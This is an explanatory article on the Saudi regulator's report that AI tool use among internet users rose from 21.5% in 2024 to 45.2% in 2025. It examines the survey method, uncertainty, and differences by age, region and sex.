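# The rise in AI tool use among internet users in Saudi Arabia to 45.2% in 2025

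## What did the Saudi regulator report?

In 2025, 45.2% of internet users in Saudi Arabia used artificial intelligence (AI) tools, up from 21.5% in 2024. These tools seem to be mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both figures come from the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), the Saudi regulator for telecommunications, information technology and space, which publishes the yearly Saudi Internet Report. CST (2025) announced the 2024 figure in May 2025. CST (2026) announced the 2025 figure in July 2026 and called it the "adoption rate" of AI tools, meaning the share of internet users who use them at all.

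The share of internet users who used AI tools rose by 23.7 percentage points in a year, or about 24 more people in every 100. The share slightly more than doubled, a relative rise of 110%. A move from 1% to 2.1% would also be a relative rise of 110%, but it would add only about one person in every 100.

Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) also reports that 33.1% of Saudi establishments used AI in 2025, with year-on-year growth of 20 percent, according to the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT), the national statistics office. The article does not make clear whether that growth is relative, which would put the share a year earlier at about 27.6%, or in percentage points, which would put it at 13.1%.

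Most internet users still did not use AI tools in 2025, although the share of non-users had fallen from 78.5% to 54.8%.

### The regulator and its report

The Saudi cabinet set up the regulator, CST, in 2001 as the Saudi Communications Commission, added information technology to its duties in 2003, and gave it the space sector and its present name in November 2022. CST says its purpose is to regulate and "empower" the communications and IT sector. It therefore has a stake in the growth it measures, which GASTAT, as a statistics office, does not have in the same way. This is a reason to want the method behind CST's user figures, though it is not evidence that they are biased. CST credits the figures only to its own studies.

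The regulator, then called CITC, released a report on 2021 in March 2022, according to Argaam's *CITC issues internet usage report for Saudi Arabia in 2021* (2022). The report on 2022 was the second edition, and the one on 2025 is the fifth. AI use is one of many topics in the latest edition. According to CST's overview of it, *Saudi Internet 2025*, the others include internet access, browsing habits, search engines, social media, mobile apps, online games, government services, shopping, cloud storage, network speeds and Saudi domain names.

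CST began publishing a figure for AI use only recently. *Saudi Internet* for 2023, the third edition, has none. Its page on online activities gives shares for things such as following news and blogs (54.8%) and taking a formal course (15.5%), but not for using AI. Its rankings of downloaded apps include a list of weather apps but no list of AI apps. The fourth edition, for 2024, drops the weather list and adds a list of AI apps, along with a page on the use of AI tools by region, sex and age, where the 21.5% figure first appears.

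CST therefore has figures for 2024 and 2025 but none for 2023, the first full year in which ChatGPT was available. Two figures are not enough to show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, or how much of the rise to 21.5% happened before 2024.

The figures below compare AI tool use with other activities in the same reports. The 2025 figures for banking, shopping and government services come from *AI Adoption Doubles as Saudi Internet Penetration Reaches 99.6%*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of the fifth edition. The rest are from CST.

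| Share of internet users in Saudi Arabia who: | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| use government services online | 95.6% | 96% | less than 1 |
| use online banking | 79.9% | nearly 86% | about 6 |
| shop online | 74% | 76.9% | 2.9 |
| spend seven hours or more online a day | 48.6% | 61.3% | 12.7 |
| use AI tools | 21.5% | 45.2% | 23.7 |

AI tool use grew more in a year than any of the other activities, but it remained well below online shopping and banking. A service that 96% of people already use has almost no room to grow, which explains part of the difference in gains. Online shopping did have room, but it gained only 2.9 points.

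CST uses the term "AI tools" but does not define it in the 2024 edition. The closest it comes is a list of the most-downloaded AI apps. ChatGPT ranks first, ahead of Google Gemini, and the other eight are also chatbots or apps that give access to them, including Microsoft Copilot, Poe and Character AI. For 2025, the Saudi Press Agency (SPA), the state news agency, gave the order as ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and noted that the Saudi platform HUMAIN was also on the list. These rankings are based on downloads rather than answers to a question about use. It is unclear whether CST would count someone as an AI tool user if they never open a chatbot but read the AI-written summaries above search results.

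### Which year the figure describes

CST issued the fifth edition on 19 July 2026. The business daily Al Eqtisadiah covered it the same day in *45.2% of internet users in Saudi Arabia adopt AI tools* (2026), which correctly dated the figure to 2025.

Three weeks later, on 9 August, SPA published a story devoted to the AI finding. The newspaper Al Yaum ran the agency's text that evening as *45.2%: a big jump in the use of AI tools in the Kingdom* (2026), and Arab News followed on 10 August. CST's July release had given the 45.2% without any earlier figure, next to statistics on mobile data and download speeds. SPA opened its story by reporting that the rate was more than double the previous year's, as shown in Asharq Al-Awsat's English version, *Saudi Arabia’s Use of AI Tools Surges to 45.2%*.

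In its August story, the Saudi daily Okaz misdated the figure, reporting that the share had reached 45.2% during 2026. The error is understandable, because SPA had linked the finding to the kingdom's "Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026". But the figure comes from an edition that describes 2025, and the same Okaz article correctly gives 2025 as the year for another number from that edition, internet use among people aged 60 to 74. The AI figure was already at least seven months old when SPA's story came out, and the campaigns of the Year of Artificial Intelligence cannot have contributed to it.

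### Who is in the 45.2%

The 45.2% is a share of internet users, who are nearly all of the population. CST put internet use at 99.6% for 2025, which means about 45.0% of all residents in the age range covered used AI tools. That range appears to be 10 to 74. The 2024 edition reported both internet use and AI use for the same six age bands, the youngest 10 to 19 and the oldest 60 to 74, and Okaz printed AI figures from the 2025 edition for the same bands.

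The same calculation for 2024, when CST put internet use at 99%, gives 21.3% of residents. The rise among residents is also about 23.7 points. New internet users can explain almost none of this rise, because so few people were still offline in 2024.

CST's 99.6% is separate from the 99.6% in GASTAT's *99.6% of individuals aged 15-74 use the internet in the Kingdom* (2026), which reports the result of the statistics office's own household survey. That survey covers a later year, 2026, and starts at age 15.

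If CST's respondents mirror the population, about 13.5 million people in Saudi Arabia used AI tools in 2025, up from about 6.4 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is 45% of the roughly 30 million people aged ten and over. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia’s population grows to 35.3M in 2024* (2025) gives GASTAT's estimate of the total population, and an age table in *Saudi Arabia*, from the Gulf migration research programme GLMM, puts the number of children under ten at about 5.3 million. Both user counts are only rough, because the 30 million includes people over 74 and the calculation uses the 2024 population for both years.

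The internet users in this figure include foreign residents, so "Saudi internet users" is the wrong name for them. Non-Saudis made up 44.4% of the population in 2024, and GASTAT's survey for 2025 found that 98.6% of them use the internet, compared with 99.3% of Saudis (Saudi Gazette, *99.3% of Saudis and 98.6% of non-Saudis use internet*, 2026). In some age groups foreign residents far outnumber citizens. Among men aged 25 to 29, for example, GLMM's table lists 1.97 million non-Saudis and 0.86 million Saudis. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East nonetheless introduced the AI figure as describing what "the Saudis" do online. CST gave no breakdown by nationality in the 2024 edition, so the rate among citizens could be higher or lower than the overall rate.

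The figure is not a share of adults either. About 5 million residents are between 10 and 19, roughly one in six of everyone aged ten and over, and CST found above-average use among them, at 53.4%. Taking them out would lower the rate for people of 20 and over to about 44%, again on the assumption that the respondents mirror the population. (Use varies a good deal by age and region, so the national average fits few groups closely.)

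The 45.2% figure does not measure AI use in the workforce. It covers internet users, including schoolchildren, students, pensioners and people without jobs, and it counts people who use a chatbot only at home. GASTAT's 33.1% figure for businesses does not measure the share of workers who use AI either, because it counts establishments. A firm counts as using AI whether one employee uses it or all of them do.

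### What an adoption rate leaves out

CST sorts people into those who use AI tools and those who do not, so a student who works with a chatbot every evening and a shopkeeper who has tried one twice may both count as users. Whether the shopkeeper counts depends on how recent a use CST asked about, and the 2024 edition does not include the wording of the question.

CST's announcements don't report how often or how intensively people use AI, though such figures exist for internet use as a whole. GASTAT found that 98% of people go online at least once a day, and CST put the share online for seven hours or more at 61.3%. Some of the coverage of AI use went further than CST did. Okaz opened its July article by calling AI a daily tool for the Saudi user, but CST's figure doesn't measure daily use and isn't limited to Saudis. A year earlier, Saudi Gazette's *21.5% of internet users in Saudi Arabia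 utilize AI tools* (2025) had said that these people "actively" used AI applications, where CST had said only that they used them.

An adoption rate of 45.2% is compatible with different amounts of growth in total use. Total use could have grown by much more than the 2.1-fold rise in adoption if people who already used the tools in 2024 relied on them more heavily in 2025. It could also have grown by less if most of the newcomers were only trying them out.

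The figure also does not distinguish free accounts from paid subscriptions, so it does not show how much people in Saudi Arabia spend on AI. *AI becomes default for Saudi consumers*, a release from the consultancy Deloitte on its 2026 consumer survey, found that people relied heavily on free tools and that much of their use was informal, with little support from employers or other organisations. CST also did not set out to measure how well the tools served their users, so the 45.2% includes people who believed a wrong answer as well as people who got a good one.

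## How was the figure measured, and how reliable is it?

CST has not published enough about its method for outsiders to check the 45.2% figure. The rise from 21.5% is far too large to be explained by chance differences in whom CST interviewed, so AI use very probably did grow. But a change in the survey question between the two years could account for part of the rise, and nothing CST has released rules that out.

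### What CST discloses

On the last page of the 2024 edition, CST lists three sources: "CST studies", SensorTower and Ookla. It listed the same three in the 2023 edition. SensorTower estimates app downloads, and Ookla runs a widely used internet speed test. Neither would know what share of people use AI tools, so the 21.5% must come from CST's own studies. CST does not describe those studies or give a sample size, question wording, interview dates, response rate or margin of error. For 2025, the CST release of July 2026 gives the 45.2% without any survey details. On its overview page, CST promises "reliable statistics" but does not explain how it collected them.

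The studies are almost certainly surveys. Saudi Gazette's article on the 2022 edition attributed one of the usage figures to "respondents", and CST probably couldn't know the age and sex of online shoppers without asking them. The studies may well continue an older survey. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia's internet penetration reaches 99% in 2024* (2025) lists CST's yearly figures for internet use, and those for 2019 and 2020 (95.7% and 97.8%) match those in a survey of individuals that CST published under its former name, CITC.

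That older survey came with a description of its method. In 2020 the regulator interviewed 11,099 people aged 10 to 74 by telephone, choosing them to reflect GASTAT's population data on region, nationality, sex and age. It reported a margin of error of ±0.93% and published a table describing the respondents. CITC's *Individuals Report* (2014), on a survey of 3,000 people aged 12 to 65, gave more detail, including a definition of an internet user, a table of when people had last gone online, and the number of people behind each chart.

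CST still runs other kinds of surveys. Its report on telecom customers' satisfaction in 2025 is based on field surveys from that year. The report defines each measure but, again, gives no sample size.

CST's announcements are very short, so many readers know the figures only from press accounts, which sometimes conflict. Middle East AI News' *45% of Saudi Internet users now use AI* gives 58.4% for people aged 10 to 19, while Okaz and Arab News give 53.4%. Scene Now's *Over 1 in 5 Internet Users in Saudi Arabia Utilise AI Tools* (2025) describes the 2024 figure for people in their twenties as "regular use", which CST had not claimed.

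### What a documented survey looks like

By contrast, the statistics office, GASTAT, explains how it conducts its household survey on internet use. According to its *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics* (2026), GASTAT chose the sample for the 2025 round in two stages. It divided the country by governorate and by urban and rural areas, and picked small census areas at random within each division. It then picked 20 households in each area, for a planned total of 19,820. GASTAT gave small regions more than their proportional share of households so that their results would be precise enough to publish. The plan included 700 households in Northern Borders and 3,440 in Riyadh.

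Interviewers collected the answers over 28 days. The questions on internet use covered the three months before the visit, so someone who had last gone online a year earlier would not count as an internet user.

GASTAT then weighted the results. A weight is the number of residents each respondent represents. If young men are 10% of the population but only 5% of the respondents, each young man's answers have to count double. GASTAT raised the weights to make up for people who did not respond, then adjusted them so the sample matched population projections by age, sex, nationality and region.

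GASTAT also published a table of outcomes, with 16,587 complete cases, 19,179 without a response and 5,051 that seem to have fallen outside the survey's scope. Excluding those 5,051 cases, about 46% responded, well below the 80% GASTAT had planned for. The outcomes add up to 40,817 cases, about twice the planned number of households, and GASTAT does not explain why. The document's notes to one formula mention people who performed Umrah, the lesser pilgrimage to Mecca, more than once, which must be left over from a different survey. Readers can spot these problems only because GASTAT published the details.

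This survey does not seem to cover AI, so it can't be used to check CST's figure. GASTAT lists 12 sections of the questionnaire, on subjects such as home internet services, children's internet use, digital content and electronic services. None is about AI, though one of them could include a question on it. The 2026 round may not cover AI either. The main results in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s internet penetration hits 99.6%* (2026) concern devices, social media, shopping and government services, and include no figure for AI.

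GASTAT is not unusual in this. It follows a 2020 manual from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which predates ChatGPT's release in 2022. An ITU expert group has since set up a subgroup on measuring AI use, which found that household surveys rarely collect such data. Some statistics offices have started collecting it. In 2025, for example, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) added a short set of questions on generative AI to its household survey.

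### How much of the rise could be chance?

Any survey that interviews only some of the population will miss the true share by a little. The usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error. If a survey team repeated the same survey many times, about 95% of its results would fall within that distance of the true share. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* use AI tools, the margin is about

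1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

CST has not published its sample size for 2024 or 2025. As an illustration, if it surveyed 5,000 people, the margin of error on the 45.2% result would be about ±1.4 points, and the true share would probably lie between 43.8% and 46.6%.

The margin of error is often wider than this, because few surveys use a simple random sample. People in the same neighbourhood tend to have similar incomes, schooling and habits, so 20 interviews on one street provide less information about the country than 20 interviews in 20 different towns. Statisticians measure this loss of information as a design effect. With a design effect of 3, 5,000 interviews are only as informative as about 1,667 from a simple random sample, and the margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3, to about ±2.4 points. A design effect of 3 is realistic for a household survey, since GASTAT assumed values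 between 2.48 and 3.875 for its regions. A telephone survey does not group people by street, so its design effect could be smaller.

The rise also has a margin of error, because both years' figures are uncertain. With 5,000 respondents in each year and a design effect of 3, that margin is about ±3.1 points, which would put the true rise between 20.6 and 26.8 points. Chance alone could produce a rise of 23.7 points only if each survey had about 85 respondents or fewer. Samples that small are very unlikely, because CST published AI rates for 13 regions.

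Figures for single regions are much less certain. With 300 respondents in a region, the margin of error is about ±5.6 points, or nearly ±10 with a design effect of 3. Samples that small are plausible, since the regulator's 2020 survey had about 300 respondents in Najran (2.7% of the total) and about 220 in Al-Baha (2%).

A margin of error covers only random sampling error. If people who spend a lot of time online are also more willing to answer surveys, the result will be too high no matter how many people CST interviews. A published margin can also understate the random sampling error. The ±0.93% for 2020 is exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 11,099 people with *p* at 50%, so it does not allow for a design effect.

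### Could CST have surveyed different kinds of people?

If a survey includes more students than it did the year before, AI use will appear to rise even if nobody has changed their habits. CST's breakdowns show that changes in the age and regional mix of the sample cannot explain much of the rise. In 2024, AI use was no higher than 27.3% in any age band and 30.5% in any region. If habits had stayed the same, even a 2025 sample drawn entirely from the region with the highest rate would have given only about 30.5%.

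The balance of men and women also seems to have been stable. In 2024, CST found that 84.8% of women, 66% of men and 74% of people overall shopped online, which implies that women made up about 43% of the total. The 2025 figures in Okaz (85.6%, 70.2% and 76.9%) imply about 44%.

Nationality is harder to check because CST gave no separate AI rates for Saudis and non-Saudis in 2024. The mix of respondents has changed sharply before. The Saudi share rose from 62% in 2019 to 78.5% in 2020, when CST interviewed by telephone because of the pandemic, and the share aged 10 to 24 fell from 27% to about 16%. In the same year, reported use of government e-services rose from 61.3% to 89.2%, and online shopping rose from about half of respondents to 75.5%, an increase about as large as the one in AI use in 2025.

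The larger share of Saudis explains little of that jump. In 2020, 76.6% of Saudis shopped online, against 71.3% of non-Saudis. Because the gap is only 5.3 points, raising the Saudi share by 16.5 points adds less than one point to the total. The pandemic is an obvious reason for more online shopping, and people may also answer differently on the telephone. There is no way to separate these influences with the published figures. CST put online shopping at only 63.7% in 2023, so part of the increase either faded or depended on the method.

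Another 16.5-point shift in the mix toward Saudis could not account for the whole 23.7-point rise in AI use. Even if every Saudi used AI tools and no foreign resident did, the shift would raise the total by only 16.5 points. The real gap in use between the two groups must be far smaller, and so must the effect.

A change in how CST reached people could matter more. If CST had interviewed by telephone in 2024 and used an online form in 2025, the 2025 respondents might have been keener on technology than other people of the same age, sex and region. CST does not state how it reached people in either year.

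### What CST's other figures suggest

If the 2025 respondents had been much keener on technology than those of 2024, their other online habits should have risen sharply as well. The table compares three editions of the Saudi Internet Report, using figures from articles in Okaz for 2025 and from CST for the rest.

| Share of internet users who: | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points, 2024 to 2025 |
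|---|---|---|---|---|
| use government services online | 95.5% | 95.6% | 96% | +0.4 |
| shop online | 63.7% | 74% | 76.9% | +2.9 |
| use online banking | 73.6% | 79.9% | 85.9% | +6.0 |
| go online with a tablet | 39% | 37.5% | 39.2% | +1.7 |
| go online with a computer | 55% | 50.7% | 47.4% | −3.3 |
| go online at work | 43.4% | 41.7% | 41.4% | −0.3 |
| go online on the move | 72% | 79.3% | 84% | +4.7 |
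| go online at home | 84.7% | 87.9% | 77.5% | −10.4 |
| spend seven hours or more online a day | 52.3% | 48.6% | 61.3% | +12.7 |
| use AI tools | not published | 21.5% | 45.2% | +23.7 |

Most of the habits changed little. Shopping, tablet use and internet use at work are the most informative, because all three had plenty of room to rise and none rose by more than 3 percentage points. This is evidence against a sweeping change in the kind of people CST surveyed. Use of government services is weaker evidence, because nearly everyone already used them in 2024.

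The share of people who spend seven hours or more online rose by 12.7 percentage points, after falling by 3.7 points the year before. Some of this rise may be real, because total internet traffic in the kingdom also grew, from 49 million terabytes in 2024 to 69 million in 2025, according to CST and Okaz. Traffic figures do not depend on survey answers.

The fall in internet use at home is harder to believe. Fixed lines, which mainly serve homes and workplaces, carried 41% of all traffic in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Total traffic also grew, so the data carried on fixed lines rose by about 70%. It would be strange if many people had stopped going online at home in the same year. More likely, CST changed the question or the answer options, or respondents understood them differently. Some may have named only the place where they use the internet most.

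CST's figure for home use also looks odd next to GASTAT's results for 2025. Saudi Gazette reported that GASTAT found 98.7% of people used the internet at home and 48.7% while travelling, whereas CST found 77.5% at home and 84% on the move. GASTAT surveys people from age 15 and CST apparently from age 10, but that difference cannot explain gaps this large. The two official surveys differ by 35 points on internet use while travelling, which is more than the whole rise in AI use.

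Similar questions can give different answers even within one edition. In its report for 2023, CST gives the share who buy goods or services online as 57.1% in a list of online activities, and as 63.7% a few pages later. One possible reason is that people forget some activities when they pick from a long list, but remember them when an interviewer asks directly.

The table shows no sign of a completely different sample, but it suggests that the result for a single question can shift by 10 percentage points or more for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. The rise in AI use is nearly twice as large as any other change in the table. If 10 of the 23.7 points came from a change in the question, AI use would still have risen by about 14 points.

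CST's internet speed figures also cannot be compared across editions without checking the notes. The 2023 edition gave an average mobile download speed of 214.6 megabits per second. The 2024 edition gave 129.2, with a footnote explaining that Ookla had switched from the mean to the median, the speed that half of the tests exceed. In the 2025 edition the median is 216, against 203 "the previous year", according to Okaz, which does not explain why the 2024 figure is no longer 129.2. The fixed-line median for 2024 stayed at 120.4. The mobile figures as first published show a steep fall and then a steep rise, mostly because the statistic changed.

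The revision to the speeds shows that CST's numbers for a given year can change from one edition to the next. It isn't evidence that the AI figures are wrong, because the speeds come from Ookla's tests and the AI rates come from survey answers.

### What "using AI tools" may have meant

The wording of the question could affect the result more than anything else. CST wrote in its 2025 announcement that 21.5% of internet users "use various types of AI tools", but this phrase describes the result, and the question put to respondents may have been worded differently.

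It is unclear whether the survey asked if people had ever used an AI tool or if they had used one recently, such as in the past three months. Asking about any past use would also count people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up more than three months ago. The resulting figure could hardly fall from one year to the next, because anyone who had used a tool once would still be counted. GASTAT has long used a three-month limit for internet use, and the regulator asked in 2014 when people had last been online. If CST asked about recent use in 2024 and any past use in 2025, the change of question would explain part of the 23.7-point increase. If it did the reverse, the true increase was larger.

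The meaning of "AI tools" is just as unclear. An article on the 2024 edition by the business news site Zawya lists smart translation and virtual assistants among AI applications, but most respondents that year probably did not think of translation apps. In the same edition, CST lists the Arabic word for "translator" as the most common Google search in the kingdom, with "translation" in fourth place. If people had counted machine translation as an AI tool, far more than 21.5% would probably have said they used one.

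People's understanding of the term can change even when the question stays the same. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above the search results may not have thought of it as AI in 2024, but may have done so a year later after hearing much more about AI. AI features in messaging apps could have a large effect, because CST found that 92.2% of internet users were on WhatsApp. As an invented example, suppose that 35% of internet users used a chatbot in 2025, and that one in six of the others counted the AI in their search engine or messaging app. The survey would then give a rate of about 46%, close to the published figure. Microsoft avoids this problem in its own estimates by using telemetry (data that software records automatically), but those estimates don't measure quite the same thing as CST's survey.

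The rate for the youngest group may also be too low. CST's age bands start at 10, and a parent who answers for a 12-year-old may not know that the child uses a chatbot for homework. A child who answers with a parent in the room may not want to mention it.

Finally, the interview dates matter because AI use was changing quickly. A rise of 23.7 points in 12 months is about 2 points a month. If CST did its interviews early in 2024 and late in 2025, the rise took nearly two years, and the yearly rise was only about half that. CST published the two editions 14 months apart, and if the interviews were also 14 months apart, the rise over 12 months would be about 20 points.

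## How does AI use differ by age and region?

The share of internet users who use AI tools at least doubled in every age group between 2024 and 2025, and it rose in all 13 regions. But in 2025, people in their twenties were still almost four times as likely to use AI tools as people aged 60 to 74, and the rate in Tabuk, in the north-west, was nearly double the rate in Jazan, in the south-west. Use falls steadily with age after the twenties, but the ranking of the regions is much harder to explain.

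### Age groups

The 2024 figures below come from the fourth edition of CST's report. Okaz printed the 2025 figures from the fifth.

| Age | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 26.4% | 53.4% | 27.0 | 2.0 |
| 20–29 | 27.3% | 55.7% | 28.4 | 2.0 |
| 30–39 | 20.8% | 46.2% | 25.4 | 2.2 |
| 40–49 | 17.2% | 37.8% | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| 50–59 | 13.5% | 27.4% | 13.9 | 2.0 |
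| 60–74 | 6.2% | 14.8% | 8.6 | 2.4 |

People in their twenties were the most likely to use AI tools in both years, but the youngest group was only 0.9 percentage points behind in 2024 and 2.3 points behind in 2025. Chance alone could produce differences that small. The youngest group also includes ten-year-olds, so older teenagers may well use AI tools more than anyone else.

AI use grew by the largest factor among people aged 60 to 74, but they still fell further behind people in their twenties. The gap between the two groups widened from 21.1 percentage points in 2024 to 40.9 in 2025. The older group started from such a low rate that keeping the gap at 21.1 points would have required its rate to reach 34.6%, more than five times its 2024 level.

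Whether older people are catching up therefore depends on the measure. Internet users in their twenties were 4.4 times as likely to use AI tools as those aged 60 to 74 in 2024 and 3.8 times as likely in 2025, so the older group gained ground in relative terms. But the share of non-users fell faster among people in their twenties, from 72.7% to 44.3%, a relative drop of 39%. Among those aged 60 to 74, it fell from 93.8% to 85.2%, a relative drop of 9%.

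The factor of 2.4 is also uncertain. If each survey had 250 respondents aged 60 to 74, the true factor could be between about 1.4 and 4.2, and AI use may not have grown faster in this group than in the others. But the gap in percentage points widened by much too much to be due to chance.

The age differences can also be read as a delay. In 2025, the rate of AI tool use among people in their fifties was 27.4%, about the same as the 2024 rate among people in their twenties (27.3%). The oldest group was further behind, with a 2025 rate below that of people in their forties in 2024.

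Lack of internet access explains very little of the age gap in AI use. Okaz reported that at least 99.9% of people in each age group between 20 and 49 used the internet in 2025, yet AI use across those groups ranged from 55.7% down to 37.8%. Among people aged 60 to 74, internet use rose from 88.9% in 2024 to 92.8% in 2025, according to Riyadh Daily's *AI Tool Adoption in Saudi Arabia Surges to 45.2%*. Counting people who are offline as non-users lowers the AI rate for that age group only from 14.8% to 13.7%. Older internet users don't avoid apps in general, since CST found in 2024 that 85.1% of those aged 60 to 74 used WhatsApp.

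The youngest group makes up about one in six residents aged ten and over, so its 27-point gain contributed about 4.5 points of the 23.7-point national rise, or less than a fifth. School programmes may have contributed to that gain, but people in their twenties, most of whom have left school, gained slightly more.

AI use also falls steeply with age in Malta and Latvia. NSO Malta, the national statistics office, found that 76.4% of internet users aged 16 to 24 used generative AI tools in 2025, against 12.5% of those aged 65 to 74. Statistics Latvia found that AI use was 72.7% and 5.7% in the same age groups. The Saudi gap is smaller, partly because CST's youngest group includes children and its oldest group starts at 60.

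### 53.4% or 58.4% for ages 10 to 19?

Middle East AI News reported a rate of 58.4% for the youngest group, which would put it ahead of people in their twenties. That figure is almost certainly a mistake. Okaz reported 53.4% in July, and Arab News and Riyadh Daily reported the same figure in August. All three ranked people in their twenties first. The two August articles probably both draw on the state news agency's story, but Okaz published its article before that story came out.

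The other age figures in the Middle East AI News article match those elsewhere, so someone may have misread a 3 as an 8. The national total doesn't show which of the two figures is correct, because the higher one would raise it by less than a percentage point. CST's announcement gives no figures by age.

### Regions

The table shows the regional rates that Okaz printed for 2025 next to each region's median age in the 2022 census, as listed by GLMM.

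| Region | AI use, 2025 | Median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabuk | 58.5% | 26.9 |
| Eastern Province | 53.8% | 29.3 |
| Madinah | 50.8% | 28.2 |
| Riyadh | 50.2% | 29.5 |
| Aseer | 48.9% | 28.2 |
| Qassim | 46.6% | 28.1 |
| Al-Baha | 46.6% | 28.9 |
| Makkah | 43.2% | 30.0 |
| Northern Borders | 42.0% | 25.9 |
| Hail | 39.7% | 28.0 |
| Al-Jouf | 35.1% | 25.3 |
| Najran | 32.2% | 26.1 |
| Jazan | 30.7% | 27.4 |

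CST's regional rates of AI use ranged from 9.5% to 30.5% in 2024. The lowest rate in 2025 was slightly above the highest in 2024, so AI use must have risen in every region. The region with the lowest rate in 2024 gained at least 21 points, which at least tripled its rate, while the rate in the highest region cannot quite have doubled. Some of the lowest region's larger relative increase may be chance, because an unusually low result from a small sample tends to be followed by a more typical one.

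The regional rates don't quite match the national one. They average about 47%, roughly two points above the published 45.2%, when weighted by the number of households in each region, using the census counts in Argaam's *Saudi Arabia’s population hits 32.2 mln in 2022*. A simple average, which counts every region equally, gives 44.5%. CST may have interviewed disproportionately many people in small regions without fully correcting for it. GASTAT planned to draw 5.1% of its own sample from Tabuk, which has 2.8% of the population, but it corrects for this with its weights. CST has not said whether it does the same.

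### What might explain the regional order?

Tabuk's rate of 58.5% is higher than the national rate for any age group, so age cannot explain its lead. Jazan's rate of 30.7% is close to the national rate for people in their fifties, although half of Jazan's population is under 27.4 years old.

Regions with older populations tend to use AI more, the reverse of the national pattern. Across the 13 regions, the rank correlation between median age and AI use is about 0.5, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Median age is a crude guide because it is lowered by small children, whom CST does not survey, and raised by foreign residents, whose median age is 33.9, compared with 25.4 for Saudis. But GASTAT's youth statistics also suggest that age explains little of the regional difference in AI use, since young people made up about 33% to 38% of the Saudi population in every region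 in 2022 and 2023.

Tabuk and Jazan also have similar demographics. Saudi households made up 63% of the total in Tabuk and 67% in Jazan at the 2022 census. Women make up 40.4% of the population in Tabuk and 42.4% in Jazan, according to *Tabouk* and *Jazan*, two pages on DataSaudi, the economy ministry's data site. Internet access is not the obstacle to AI use in Jazan either, because 98.8% of people there were online in 2025.

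Education may account for some of Jazan's low rate. DataSaudi puts illiteracy there in 2017 at 18.1% among women and 6.9% among men, or about 12% overall. Even if none of those people used AI tools and everyone else in Jazan used them at the national rate, the region would reach about 40%, roughly 9 points above CST's figure. Illiteracy has probably fallen since 2017, which would make the effect smaller. Jobs could also matter, since more than a third of registered employees in Jazan work in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, and only 9% are professionals. But this would help explain the gap with Tabuk only if Tabuk's workforce were very different.

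Population density does not predict AI use. Tabuk had 6.5 people per square kilometre in 2022 and Najran had 4.6, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking. Jazan, which ranks last, had 105. But density is a poor measure of how many people live in cities, because most people in a sparsely populated region may live in one town. About 70% of Tabuk's population lives in the governorate around its capital, according to census figures in City Population's *Tabūk*. Living in a city does not seem decisive either, because Makkah, which includes Jeddah and the city of Mecca, ranks eighth, below the national average.

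Tabuk is also the site of NEOM, the huge development that the government is building on the Red Sea coast. MISA, the investment ministry, credits NEOM with a digital transformation across the region, but this is promotional material and includes no figures on AI use. For an influx of technically skilled workers to explain Tabuk's rate, they would have to make up about 24% of the region's internet users, assuming that all of them used AI tools and everyone else did so at the national rate. NEOM could also have influenced other residents through training or jobs with its suppliers, but no one seems to have tested this, and Tabuk's lead has no established explanation.

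Tabuk's lead may be partly due to chance. The margin of error for a small region could be close to 10 points, and Tabuk is only 4.7 points ahead of the Eastern Province, so another survey might well put a different region first. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the 27.8-point gap between Tabuk and Jazan. In 2024, CST's regional rates spanned only 16.2 points for online shopping and 13.9 points for online banking, and some of those differences were presumably real rather than chance. Rates near 50% vary slightly more by chance than rates near 75%, but if the 2025 survey was about as large as the previous one, chance would probably spread the AI rates over no more than about 18 points.

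## Why is reported AI use higher among women than men?

In 2025, 52.8% of female internet users in Saudi Arabia used AI tools, compared with 39.4% of male users. No one has established why. The kingdom's large, mostly male foreign workforce probably explains less than half of the gap. Much of the rest seems to be connected with studying.

The table combines the 2025 rates in Okaz with those for 2024 from CST.

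| | Women and girls | Men and boys | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27.7% | 17% | 10.7 | 1.63 |
| 2025 | 52.8% | 39.4% | 13.4 | 1.34 |

The gap between women and men grew in percentage points, but the ratio of women's rate to men's fell because men's rate grew 2.3-fold and women's 1.9-fold. If CST surveyed 5,000 people each year, chance alone could have widened the gap by 2.7 points. The gap itself would still be too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about ±3 points, or ±5 with a design effect of 3.

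CST's 2024 edition does not say in words which sex has the 27.7% rate and which has the 17% rate, but the higher rate must be women's. The overall rate of 21.5% is closer to 17% than to 27.7%, so the group with the higher rate must be the smaller one, at about 42% of the total. Women are the smaller group in the same edition's figures for heavy internet use, which are labelled by sex. Those figures show that 51.7% of women, 46.2% of men and 48.6% of everyone spent seven hours or more a day online, which makes women about 44% of the total.

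Most AI users in Saudi Arabia are men, despite the higher rate among women, because far more men than women live in the kingdom. Applying the 2025 rates to GLMM's population table gives about 5.6 million female users and 7.5 million male users. Men also account for more of the growth, with roughly 4.3 million new users against 2.7 million women. The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Tool Usage Doubles in a Year* describes the doubling as led by women, which is true of the rates but not of the number of users.

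### Men led in most earlier studies

Research elsewhere has usually found the opposite gap. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. It also estimated that women made up 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website between November 2022 and May 2024.

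Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official registers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and differences in occupation do not fully explain this gap.

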